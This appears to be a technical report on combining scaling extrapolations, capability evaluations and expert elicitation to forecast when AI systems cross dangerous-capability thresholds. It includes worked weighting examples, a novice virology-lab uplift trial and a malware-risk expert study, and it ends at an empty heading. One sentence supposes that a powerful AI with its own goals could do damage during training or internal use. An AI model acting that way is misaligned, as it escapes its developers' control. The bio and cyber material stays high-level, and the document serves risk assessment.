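# Weighting Scaling Extrapolations, Evaluations and Expert Judgment in Forecasts of Dangerous AI Capabilities

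## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities estimate when AI systems will be able to cause severe harm or substantially help people who want to cause it. AI companies and governments use them to judge how soon stronger safeguards have to be ready. Forecasters work from three kinds of evidence: trends across past AI systems, tests of current systems, and expert judgment. These often suggest quite different dates, so anyone who needs a single probability has to decide how much weight to give each. Statisticians have general methods for combining forecasts, and climate scientists have argued for years over whether some of their models deserve more weight than others. Very little of that work deals with AI, so applying it to these forecasts requires inference.

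### Capabilities and thresholds

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm or substantially help someone cause it. Developers do not track every worrying ability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five conditions for preparing in advance: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last condition explains much of the interest in forecasting, because a developer that waits for irreversible harm before acting cannot undo it.

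Dangerous capabilities come in degrees, so developers and governments set capability thresholds, which are the levels at which they have said they will act. Anthropic, which develops the Claude systems, once defined a capability threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability" that signals both more risk under the existing safeguards and a need for better ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces this definition.

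The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, but it doesn't quantify "significantly", which makes the threshold hard to apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold provisionally crossed in May 2025, as a precaution, and nearly a year later still found it hard to be confident whether a given system passes. A higher threshold covers systems that could replace the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

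The threshold for automated AI research is more exact. Anthropic will treat it as met if its AI systems could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI systems are doing the research. Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one year. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at the doubled rate it would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

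Unusually, this threshold counts a doubling that Anthropic observes "or expect[s]", so a forecast alone can trigger it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this happened on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future systems and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest system, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that this system did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the assessment was about a single system and the statement to investors was about where the research is heading.

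Even when a threshold fixes what to do, someone has to forecast when it will be reached if the response takes a long time to prepare. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the attraction of thresholds as letting parties agree who will act and how without predicting when. That works well if the response is quick. But Anthropic's planned response to automated AI research includes ambitious security research projects and complete logs of all critical development work, which no company is likely to finish between a test result and a release.

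For some risks, even testing a system immediately after training can be too late. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, distinguish misuse by people from harm by an AI system acting on its own. A developer that finds a misuse risk after training can still prevent the misuse by not releasing the system, provided nobody steals it. A powerful system with its own goals could do damage during training or internal use, before the developer decides whether to release it.

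Governments have begun to ask for such forecasts. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign its safety chapter to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a system that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by any of their existing systems. Developers may give date ranges or probability distributions and may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts, but they must state their assumptions. The requirement includes no rule for combining estimates that disagree.

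### Three kinds of evidence

A scaling extrapolation starts from data on past AI systems, such as their release dates, the computing power that went into them, and their scores on tests of general ability. The forecaster fits a trend and continues it to the level that seems to correspond to the threshold, which gives a date with a margin of error. These forecasts usually fail because the trend changes. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the pace of research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR stressed that much of the evidence had several plausible readings. Still, a forecaster who had continued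 the older trend would have set the date too late. The margin of error would have given little warning, because it usually measures the scatter around a trend and leaves out the chance that the trend will change.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an existing AI system can do. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and try to get the system's best performance on them. Success proves that the system has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security test. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several. Tests can also overstate the danger. Anterola and colleagues report that leading AI systems score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about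 22% for experts. But in Anthropic's own trials of real assistance, which had small samples, the improvement stayed just below the twofold level that the company had set as a warning sign.

A test score also gives no information about dates without an assumption about the next system, usually that milder precursor abilities appear well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that nobody can yet show that this gap exists or how wide it is. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would leave a margin for sixfold scaling, but in October 2024 the company conceded that its techniques could not confidently predict that margin (Anthropic, 2026).

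Expert judgment produces a probability or a date from whatever the experts know, including things that no dataset records, such as how often beginners' laboratory work goes wrong. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that a change of framing can move survey answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. In biology, sophisticated attacks have essentially no modern record, so, as Anterola and colleagues put it, experts' estimates remain structured opinion that cannot be corrected against outcomes.

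The three kinds of evidence overlap. Experts read the trend charts and test results before they answer, and extrapolators fit their trends to test scores. Agreement between two kinds of evidence can therefore support a forecast less than it seems to.

### Probabilities and how to score them

A full forecast is a probability distribution over dates. It is convenient to state it cumulatively, as the probability that an AI system will have crossed the threshold by each date. A forecaster might give 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2040, leaving 20% for later or never. Another forecaster with the same median of 2030 might give 30% by the end of 2027, which is a very different forecast for anyone planning next year's safeguards. Comparing their probabilities for a fixed date shows this difference, which comparing their medians would hide.

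A source here means anything that yields a forecast to be combined. It is well calibrated if events to which it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list their absence among the main weaknesses of the field. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

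The log score rewards both calibration and informativeness. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a source gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. Suppose a source gives a probability of 0.80 that a system will cross the threshold by the fixed date. If one does, the score is ln 0.80 = −0.22. If none does, the score is ln 0.20 = −1.61, because the source gave that outcome a probability of only 0.20. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a source that gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

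Forecasters maximize their expected logarithmic score by stating the probability they believe, so exaggerating doesn't help. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only at the maximum, p = q.

Finally, a weighted average combines the sources' forecasts. Each source i has a probability pᵢ and a nonnegative weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to one. The combined forecast is the sum of the products wᵢpᵢ. Whatever the weights, it cannot be lower than the lowest individual forecast or higher than the highest.

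### Four forecasts, two averages

This report uses one example throughout, with invented numbers. Four sources each give a probability that some AI system will cross a particular threshold by a fixed date. Two of them, extrapolations A and B, fit slightly different curves to the same data.

| Source | Probability | Weight in plain average | Weight in average by kind | Log score if crossed | Log score if not |
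|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation A | 0.80 | 1/4 | 1/6 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Extrapolation B | 0.76 | 1/4 | 1/6 | −0.27 | −1.43 |
| Evaluation-based estimate | 0.40 | 1/4 | 1/3 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| Expert panel | 0.20 | 1/4 | 1/3 | −1.61 | −0.22 |

The plain average is (0.80 + 0.76 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.54. Averaging by kind of evidence first merges the two extrapolations into 0.78, then takes (0.78 + 0.40 + 0.20)/3 = 0.46. A planner who acts when a crossing is more likely than not would act at 0.54 but not at 0.46.

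The plain average weights each forecast equally, while the average by kind weights each kind of evidence equally. In the plain average, one body of trend data gets half the weight because two analysts happened to fit curves to it. A third analyst with a third curve at 0.78 would raise the plain average to 0.59 and leave the average by kind at 0.46. This is a good reason to prefer 0.46 if B adds nothing to A. But if the choice of curve is itself a large source of error, B carries some information of its own, and the right weight for the pair lies somewhere between one third and one half. Neither average accounts for reliability. Someone with good grounds for trusting the extrapolations over the panel could defend a figure well above 0.54, and someone with good grounds for trusting the panel more could defend one well below 0.46.

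The outcome will do little to show whether 0.54 or 0.46 was the better forecast. If a system crosses the threshold, 0.54 gets a log score of −0.62 and 0.46 gets −0.78; if none does, the scores are reversed. The difference of 0.16 corresponds to odds of only 54 to 46 in favor of whichever figure did better. Even if 0.54 were exactly right, it would take about 230 independent questions of this sort for the expected evidence to favor it over 0.46 by twenty to one. The choice between them therefore has to rest mostly on what the sources measure, how they have erred before, and what they have in common.

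Climate scientists have worked on the same problem for longer. They have many imperfect models of a single future and little chance to check the long-range projections. The comparison is limited because climate models share well-established physics, which AI forecasting lacks, and because forecasters can check many AI forecasts within a few years.

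## Getting unlike forecasts to answer the same question

The four sources in the example all gave a probability for the same event, but real sources rarely do. Most extrapolations predict a test score, an evaluation describes one system on the day of the test, and an expert panel may have answered a question about harm. No choice of weights can fix this, because averaging the probabilities of different events does not give the probability of any of them.

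This mistake can also change the average more than the choice of weights does. Suppose the two extrapolations' figures, 0.80 and 0.76, were probabilities that some system reaches a certain score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a common scoring rule. Suppose also that a system with that score has a 60% chance of being over the threshold, and a system with a lower score has no chance. The extrapolations' probabilities for the threshold would then be 0.48 and 0.46, and the plain average of the four sources would fall from 0.54 to 0.38, whereas switching from the plain average to the average by kind moved it by only 0.08. The extrapolations would also be close to the evaluation-based estimate of 0.40, so most of their disagreement with it would have come from answering a different question.

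Besides a date, a shared question should state which AI systems count, how much effort has gone into getting their best performance, what the user could have done without AI, and who decides whether a system has crossed the threshold. Even thresholds that sound alike can describe different events. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on the additional harm expected, while OpenAI's depends on what the system can do. The same system could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, so forecasters need to convert a forecast for one before averaging it with forecasts for the other.

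### The links between computing power and a threshold

A forecast that starts from computing power has to pass through four links before it says anything about a capability threshold.

| Link | Sources that enter here | Main errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power or date → general ability | Scaling extrapolations | The trend changes; developers keep their computing power secret |
| General ability → benchmark score | Extrapolations that start from a general scale | Systems specialize; tests contain faulty tasks; testers differ in effort |
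| Benchmark score → real-world capability | Evaluations | Test tasks are tidier than real work; users differ in skill |
| Real-world capability → threshold | Trials with human participants | The threshold's wording is vague; data are scarce |

An expert panel can directly estimate the probability of crossing the threshold. Its members still have to reason through the same intermediate steps, but they do it in their heads, so nobody can inspect them.

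Little data exists for the first link. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected public records on 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon. The time horizon, which METR publishes, is the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes about half the time. Of the 27 closed systems, which outsiders can use but not download, 19 had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 downloadable systems had a time horizon.

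Tests also change over time. METR revised its time-horizon test, and Costa compared the old and new results for the seven systems in the sample that had both. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose 1.21 times as fast as the old ones, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At the central estimate, two systems that differed tenfold on the old version would differ about sixteenfold on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series would see an acceleration caused partly by the change of test.

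### From release dates to benchmark scores

One reason to extrapolate from release dates rather than training compute is that compute figures may be missing. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by testing six methods, which combine two inputs (the logarithm of training compute, or the release date) with three ways of predicting a benchmark score.

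The direct route fits an S-shaped curve in one step, score = σ(ax + b), where x is the input, a and b are fitted constants, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). This shape suits scores because they cannot go below zero or above 100% and tend to rise fastest in between. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the curve only to frontier systems, meaning those that no earlier system (or none with less compute) had beaten.

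The other two routes take two steps. First, a straight line, z = cx + d, predicts general ability z from the input x. Then an S-shaped curve, score = σ(ez + f), converts ability into a benchmark score. The line is fitted only to frontier systems. The curve is fitted to all systems, which provides much more data but assumes that ability and score are related in the same way for frontier and other systems.

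One measure of general ability was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. The other was PC-1, the first principal component of the benchmark results, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among systems.

To test the methods on the past, the researchers took 38 systems with scores on six benchmarks and divided them into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for frontier systems, in percentage points (root mean square), were:

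| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance best when it was first used to estimate general ability. This is plausible because later release dates reflect both more compute and better algorithms. But there were few frontier systems to predict, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the ranking of methods is weak evidence about how well they forecast a year ahead. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used this two-step method with Elo as the measure of general ability, because almost every leading system had an Elo rating.

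They then had to decide how much elicitation to assume. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance from a system, for example by giving it better instructions, tools and supporting software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the real programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with the researchers' own simple software, and 62.2% with the best publicly known software. The researchers therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own tests of 17 systems, and a high-elicitation forecast that added the best published results.

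For January 2026, they predicted a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore about six points too high.

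That is a small error for a forecast made eleven months ahead, and it arose because the fitted curve had a ceiling of 100% although some of the benchmark's tests were faulty. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that AI systems failed most often and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score at most about 84%. It could score higher if it had picked up the expected answers in training, which OpenAI also considered a serious problem.

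The same oversight affects the forecast date for a score of 90%, which was March 2026 with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The researchers got this interval by refitting their curves to thousands of resampled versions of the data, keeping the same ceiling each time.

Leading systems' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. It would therefore have been a serious mistake to read the slow gains on SWE-bench Verified as a slowdown in AI.

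The forecasts for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, were 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives figures of 55% and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, both within that range. The forecast for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, used results from only eight systems. The expected date for AI systems to match the human expert baseline was around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

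### Many benchmarks on one scale

Since any single benchmark can hit a ceiling, it helps to use many at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place AI systems and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Each system m has an ability Cₘ, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score = σ(α_b(Cₘ − D_b)).

A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a system whose ability is one unit higher should score 73%.

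The method works because tests overlap. If one system has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B make A and C comparable. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. The equation fits equally well if the whole scale is shifted or stretched, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

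The fit uses no data on dates or compute, yet the ability of the leading systems rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line to October 2028 gives an ability of around 4.4.

It is hard to tell what a system with an ability of 4.4 could do, so Ho and colleagues related ability (C) to METR's time horizons and found that the horizon grows in proportion to e^(3.69C). They estimated a horizon of about 17 weeks for late 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion magnifies errors, since a difference of 0.2 units in ability, about the spread among the ten best systems at the time, doubles the time horizon.

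The extrapolation's main assumption is that the trend stays linear. When Ho and colleagues repeated their forecast using only data up to September 2024, it came out somewhat too low, probably because developers had just begun to release reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A search for breaks in the trend suggested that the pace had nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The method isn't very reliable, since it also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But the faster pace is above the interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and if it continued for three years, it would add 0.42 units to the forecast and make the time horizon almost five times as long.

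The scale also assumes that one number can describe a system's ability. This works well on most benchmarks, but Claude systems did better at coding and worse at interpreting images than their number predicted. Such specialization is a bigger problem for forecasting dangerous capabilities, which may depend on one narrow skill. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the scale without adding any information, much like giving extrapolations A and B full weight each.

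Other ways of building the scale give different growth rates. *BRIDGE*, a method from early 2026, infers how hard each task is from the performance of AI systems and converts that difficulty into human working time. The paper reports that the length of task leading systems can do doubles about every six months, which would multiply it by 64 in three years. The conversion by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of about 440 over the same period. Both trends fit past data well, so fit alone gives little reason to prefer either.

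### What a test score says about real help

An evaluation enters the chain later than an extrapolation and doesn't require predicting where the trend is going. Its result is a lower bound that depends on elicitation, as the two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. The bound can rise after release, when users write better software for an unchanged system. Anyone making an estimate from an evaluation therefore has to state how much elicitation they assume, and should apply the same assumption to the other sources.

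The error can run the other way at the next link, because a high score does not necessarily mean that the system helps anyone in practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, says that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists and much less useful for showing how likely people are to use it or how much difference it would make.

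A randomized trial is the most direct way to find out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI systems and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently in a real laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

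The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Among the core tasks, the gap was largest for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

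Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main comparison could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more useful to a forecaster than the finding of no significant difference, because it can be converted into the probability of a specific event. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success on such a task.

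That probability applies to the AI systems of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Much stronger systems have since replaced all of these, so the trial is weak evidence of how much help a novice could get at the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

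The trial is more informative about the gap between tests and practice. The researchers had chosen these AI systems for their strong results on biology benchmarks and gave participants versions without the usual safety filters. But experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The AI systems often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks.

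### Asking experts what a score means

Trials like this are slow and expensive, and no one has run one for most of the dangerous capabilities. The alternative is to ask experts to estimate real-world probabilities from test results. SaferAI, a research organization, has developed this approach furthest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to break a route to harm into measurable steps and assign a number to each.

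A pilot study shows how the translation works for one step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group that tries to create malware for an attack on a large company. The experts were told to assume that the group has a 25% chance of success without AI. They saw five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI system could solve. They estimated alone first, discussed their estimates in one of two small groups, and then revised them.

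Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding what they were asked. For the easiest task, the remaining five gave final estimates between 25.5% and 28%. For the hardest, three gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while the other two both gave 38%. The higher estimates came from one discussion group, which thought that a system able to solve such tasks would greatly help the many criminals who lack technical skill. The lower ones came from another group, which thought that the exercises were too neat, since real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once. The five estimates average 58%, but nobody gave a figure between 38% and 70%.

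Part of the disagreement came from the question. Participants asked how strong the company's defenses were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the system could solve the task every time or just once. Some also noticed that they felt inclined to give higher numbers because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The later study by Murray and colleagues covers whole attacks in nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It calculates the expected annual damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Nine experts estimated how AI would change these factors for ransomware attacks on small companies. As the benchmark tasks got harder, their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, spread further apart, while their estimates of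 the chance of success stayed about as close together as before.

Multiplying the factors makes this worse. If each of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about four. If all four are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of sixteen. Independence is hard to defend here because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others, as Jackson and colleagues observe.

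One scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, so SaferAI had AI systems play the experts for the other eight. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. They also gave narrower uncertainty ranges for highly capable AI systems, so a forecaster who gave more weight to sources with narrower ranges would favor the simulated panel without good reason. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of their exact figures yet, and present the figures as a way for experts to find out where they disagree.

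### A sharp forecast and a vague threshold

The pilot study's numbers show what the last links can do to a precise forecast. Suppose a threshold counts as crossed when an AI system raises the criminal group's chance of creating malware from 25% to at least 50%. Suppose also that an extrapolation gives a 95% probability that, by some date, a system will reliably solve the hardest of the five tasks. Write S for that event and T for crossing the threshold. Then

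P(T) = P(S) × P(T given S) + P(not S) × P(T given not S).

For simplicity, this example treats the last term as zero. Three of the five experts thought that a system able to solve the hardest task would bring the criminals above 50%, and two thought it would not. If every expert were certain and all were weighted equally, P(T given S) would be 0.60, and the forecast for the threshold would be 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

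Real experts would not be certain. If each allows a 15% chance that the true figure lies on the other side of 50%, P(T given S) becomes 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57, and the forecast falls to 0.54. The forecast would be 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 using the optimistic group's view of how much exercises reveal, and 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.14 using the skeptical group's.

So a near-certain forecast for the benchmark translates into a probability of only 0.54 for crossing the threshold. Setting P(S) to 1 would raise that only to 0.57. Learning which group of experts was right would move it to 0.81 or 0.14, so a trial of real malware development, or something close to it, would improve this forecast far more than a better-fitting curve.

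## Precision and reliability

Precision is how narrow a stated distribution is, which anyone can see from the forecast itself. Reliability is how well the stated probabilities match what happens on questions of the relevant kind, so judging it takes a record of outcomes. Even when all the sources forecast the same event, a narrow range is not enough reason to give a source the most weight, because forecasters set their own ranges and a narrow one may only mean that they have left something out.

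Suppose an analyst extrapolates a trend and expects an AI system to cross a threshold in 18 months, with a standard deviation of 3 months. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this means a 95% probability that the system will cross the threshold in about 12 to 24 months. If only half of the analyst's earlier 95% intervals contained the actual date, the forecast is precise but unreliable.

### Weighting by inverse variance

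The usual statistical argument for trusting precise sources is short. Two sources estimate the same date, and the variances of their errors (the squares of the standard deviations) are σ₁² and σ₂². Give them weights w and 1 − w. If their errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

The slope of V with respect to w is 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂². V is smallest where this slope is zero, which gives w/(1 − w) = σ₂²/σ₁². Each source's weight is therefore proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of its variance, and the same rule holds for more than two sources. With two sources, these weights give V = 1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

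Now suppose that an expert panel gives 48 months with a standard deviation of 12. The variances are 9 for the extrapolation and 144 for the panel, so the extrapolation gets 16 times the panel's weight. The pooled date is (16 × 18 + 48)/17, or about 20 months, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The panel expected the crossing two and a half years later than the analyst did, but including its estimate moves the date by less than two months.

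These weights are the best available only if both sources are right on average, their errors are independent and their stated standard deviations are accurate. The last condition matters most here because each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the stated standard deviation. The rule therefore rewards overconfidence, since an analyst who halves the stated figure, sincerely or not, gets four times the weight without having learned anything. With a stated standard deviation of 6 months, the weights would have been 4 to 1 and the pooled date 24 months.

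In this example, the gap between the forecasts gives some reason to doubt their stated errors. The forecasts are 30 months apart, but if the stated errors were accurate, the typical gap would be √(9 + 144) = 12.4 months, and a gap of at least 30 months would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The pooled standard deviation does not reflect this disagreement, because the formula for V contains the variances but not the dates. It would still be 2.9 months if the sources were ten years apart.

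### Error that the stated range leaves out

Discrepancy is error caused by a model's wrong structure. The analyst's standard deviation of 3 months might cover only the scatter around the fitted line, not a change of trend or a test score that means less than it seems to. If the discrepancy is independent of the scatter, their variances add, so a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 12 months raises the extrapolation's variance from 9 to 153, slightly more than the panel's 144.

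| Discrepancy added to the extrapolation (months) | Its weight | Pooled date (months) | Pooled standard deviation (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 20 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 76% | 25 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 48% | 33 | 8.6 |
| 24 | 20% | 42 | 10.8 |

If the true discrepancy is 12 months and the forecaster ignores it, the pooled date of 20 months has a real standard deviation of 11.7 months, four times the stated one. A plain average of the two dates would have a standard deviation of 8.6 months, almost exactly the lowest possible.

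The panel may also have a discrepancy, because its members can share a mistaken assumption that neither their individual uncertainty nor their disagreement would reveal. If the panel's dates also contain a hidden error of 12 months, the extrapolation's weight goes back up to 65% and the pooled date falls to 28 months. Anyone who adds discrepancy to only one source should have a reason to think the other already includes it.

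The most direct way to estimate discrepancy is a backtest, in which analysts fit the trend to data up to some past date, forecast 18 months ahead, and compare the result with what happened. If the forecasts typically miss by 12.4 months when the stated error is 3, the discrepancy is √(12.4² − 3²) ≈ 12 months. But modern AI history contains few separate 18-month periods, and even ten independent backtests would leave a 95% interval for the typical error from 0.7 to about 1.75 times the estimate. Because the weight depends on the square of the error, it would be about six times as large at one end of that interval as at the other, before allowing for the panel. Analysts also know how the past turned out and may choose a method because it would have worked.

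Forecasters can also compare models with different structures. Growth in task length that takes 36 months on the trend in *BRIDGE* takes about 25 months on the trend implied by Ho and colleagues' conversion. A forecaster who relies on either trend should allow for a difference of this size. The forecast could be off by more, because both trends assume progress will continue at a steady pace.

Forecasters need judgment to account for possibilities that are missing from both the data and the models. Suppose a forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance that a shortage of computing power will delay the date by three years. That alone adds a standard deviation of about 11 months and makes the expected date 3.6 months later. A chance that AI systems will speed up research makes the expected date earlier. Discrepancy is often lopsided in this way, and widening a forecast equally on both sides does not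 capture that.

The error also grows with the distance of the forecast. Suppose an extrapolation is off by 2 months when it looks six months ahead. If progress fluctuates randomly around a steady rate, the fluctuations partly cancel and the error grows with the square root of the distance, reaching 3.5 months at 18 months. If the analyst has the rate slightly wrong, the error grows in proportion to the distance, reaching 6 months. If the rate itself drifts, the error grows with the distance to the power of 1.5, reaching about 10 months. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed suggests that drift is a concern. A small error over a test period of a few months therefore gives little assurance about a forecast for three years ahead.

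### What recalibration can repair

A forecaster with a record can use it to correct new forecasts, which is known as recalibration. For dates, this can mean moving the forecast by the average past error and widening its range until past outcomes fall inside it as often as they should. For a probability p, a common method adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)).

The constants a and b come from past forecasts, and p′ is the corrected probability. A value of b below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts toward 0.50. For example, with a = 0 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 0.80 becomes 0.67 and one of 0.20 becomes 0.33. A positive a raises every probability, which suits a source whose forecasts have regularly been too low.

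Recalibration can correct a consistent bias, but it cannot supply knowledge that the source lacks. As long as b is positive, the corrected forecasts stay in the same order, so a source that couldn't tell likely events from unlikely ones still can't. Recalibration also fails when the source's bias changes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and traced those that were too slow to two mistakes. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also not fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% is likely to go on to rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%, in the same amount of time. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. A correction based on his earlier record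 would have made these later forecasts too fast.

### The record on AI progress

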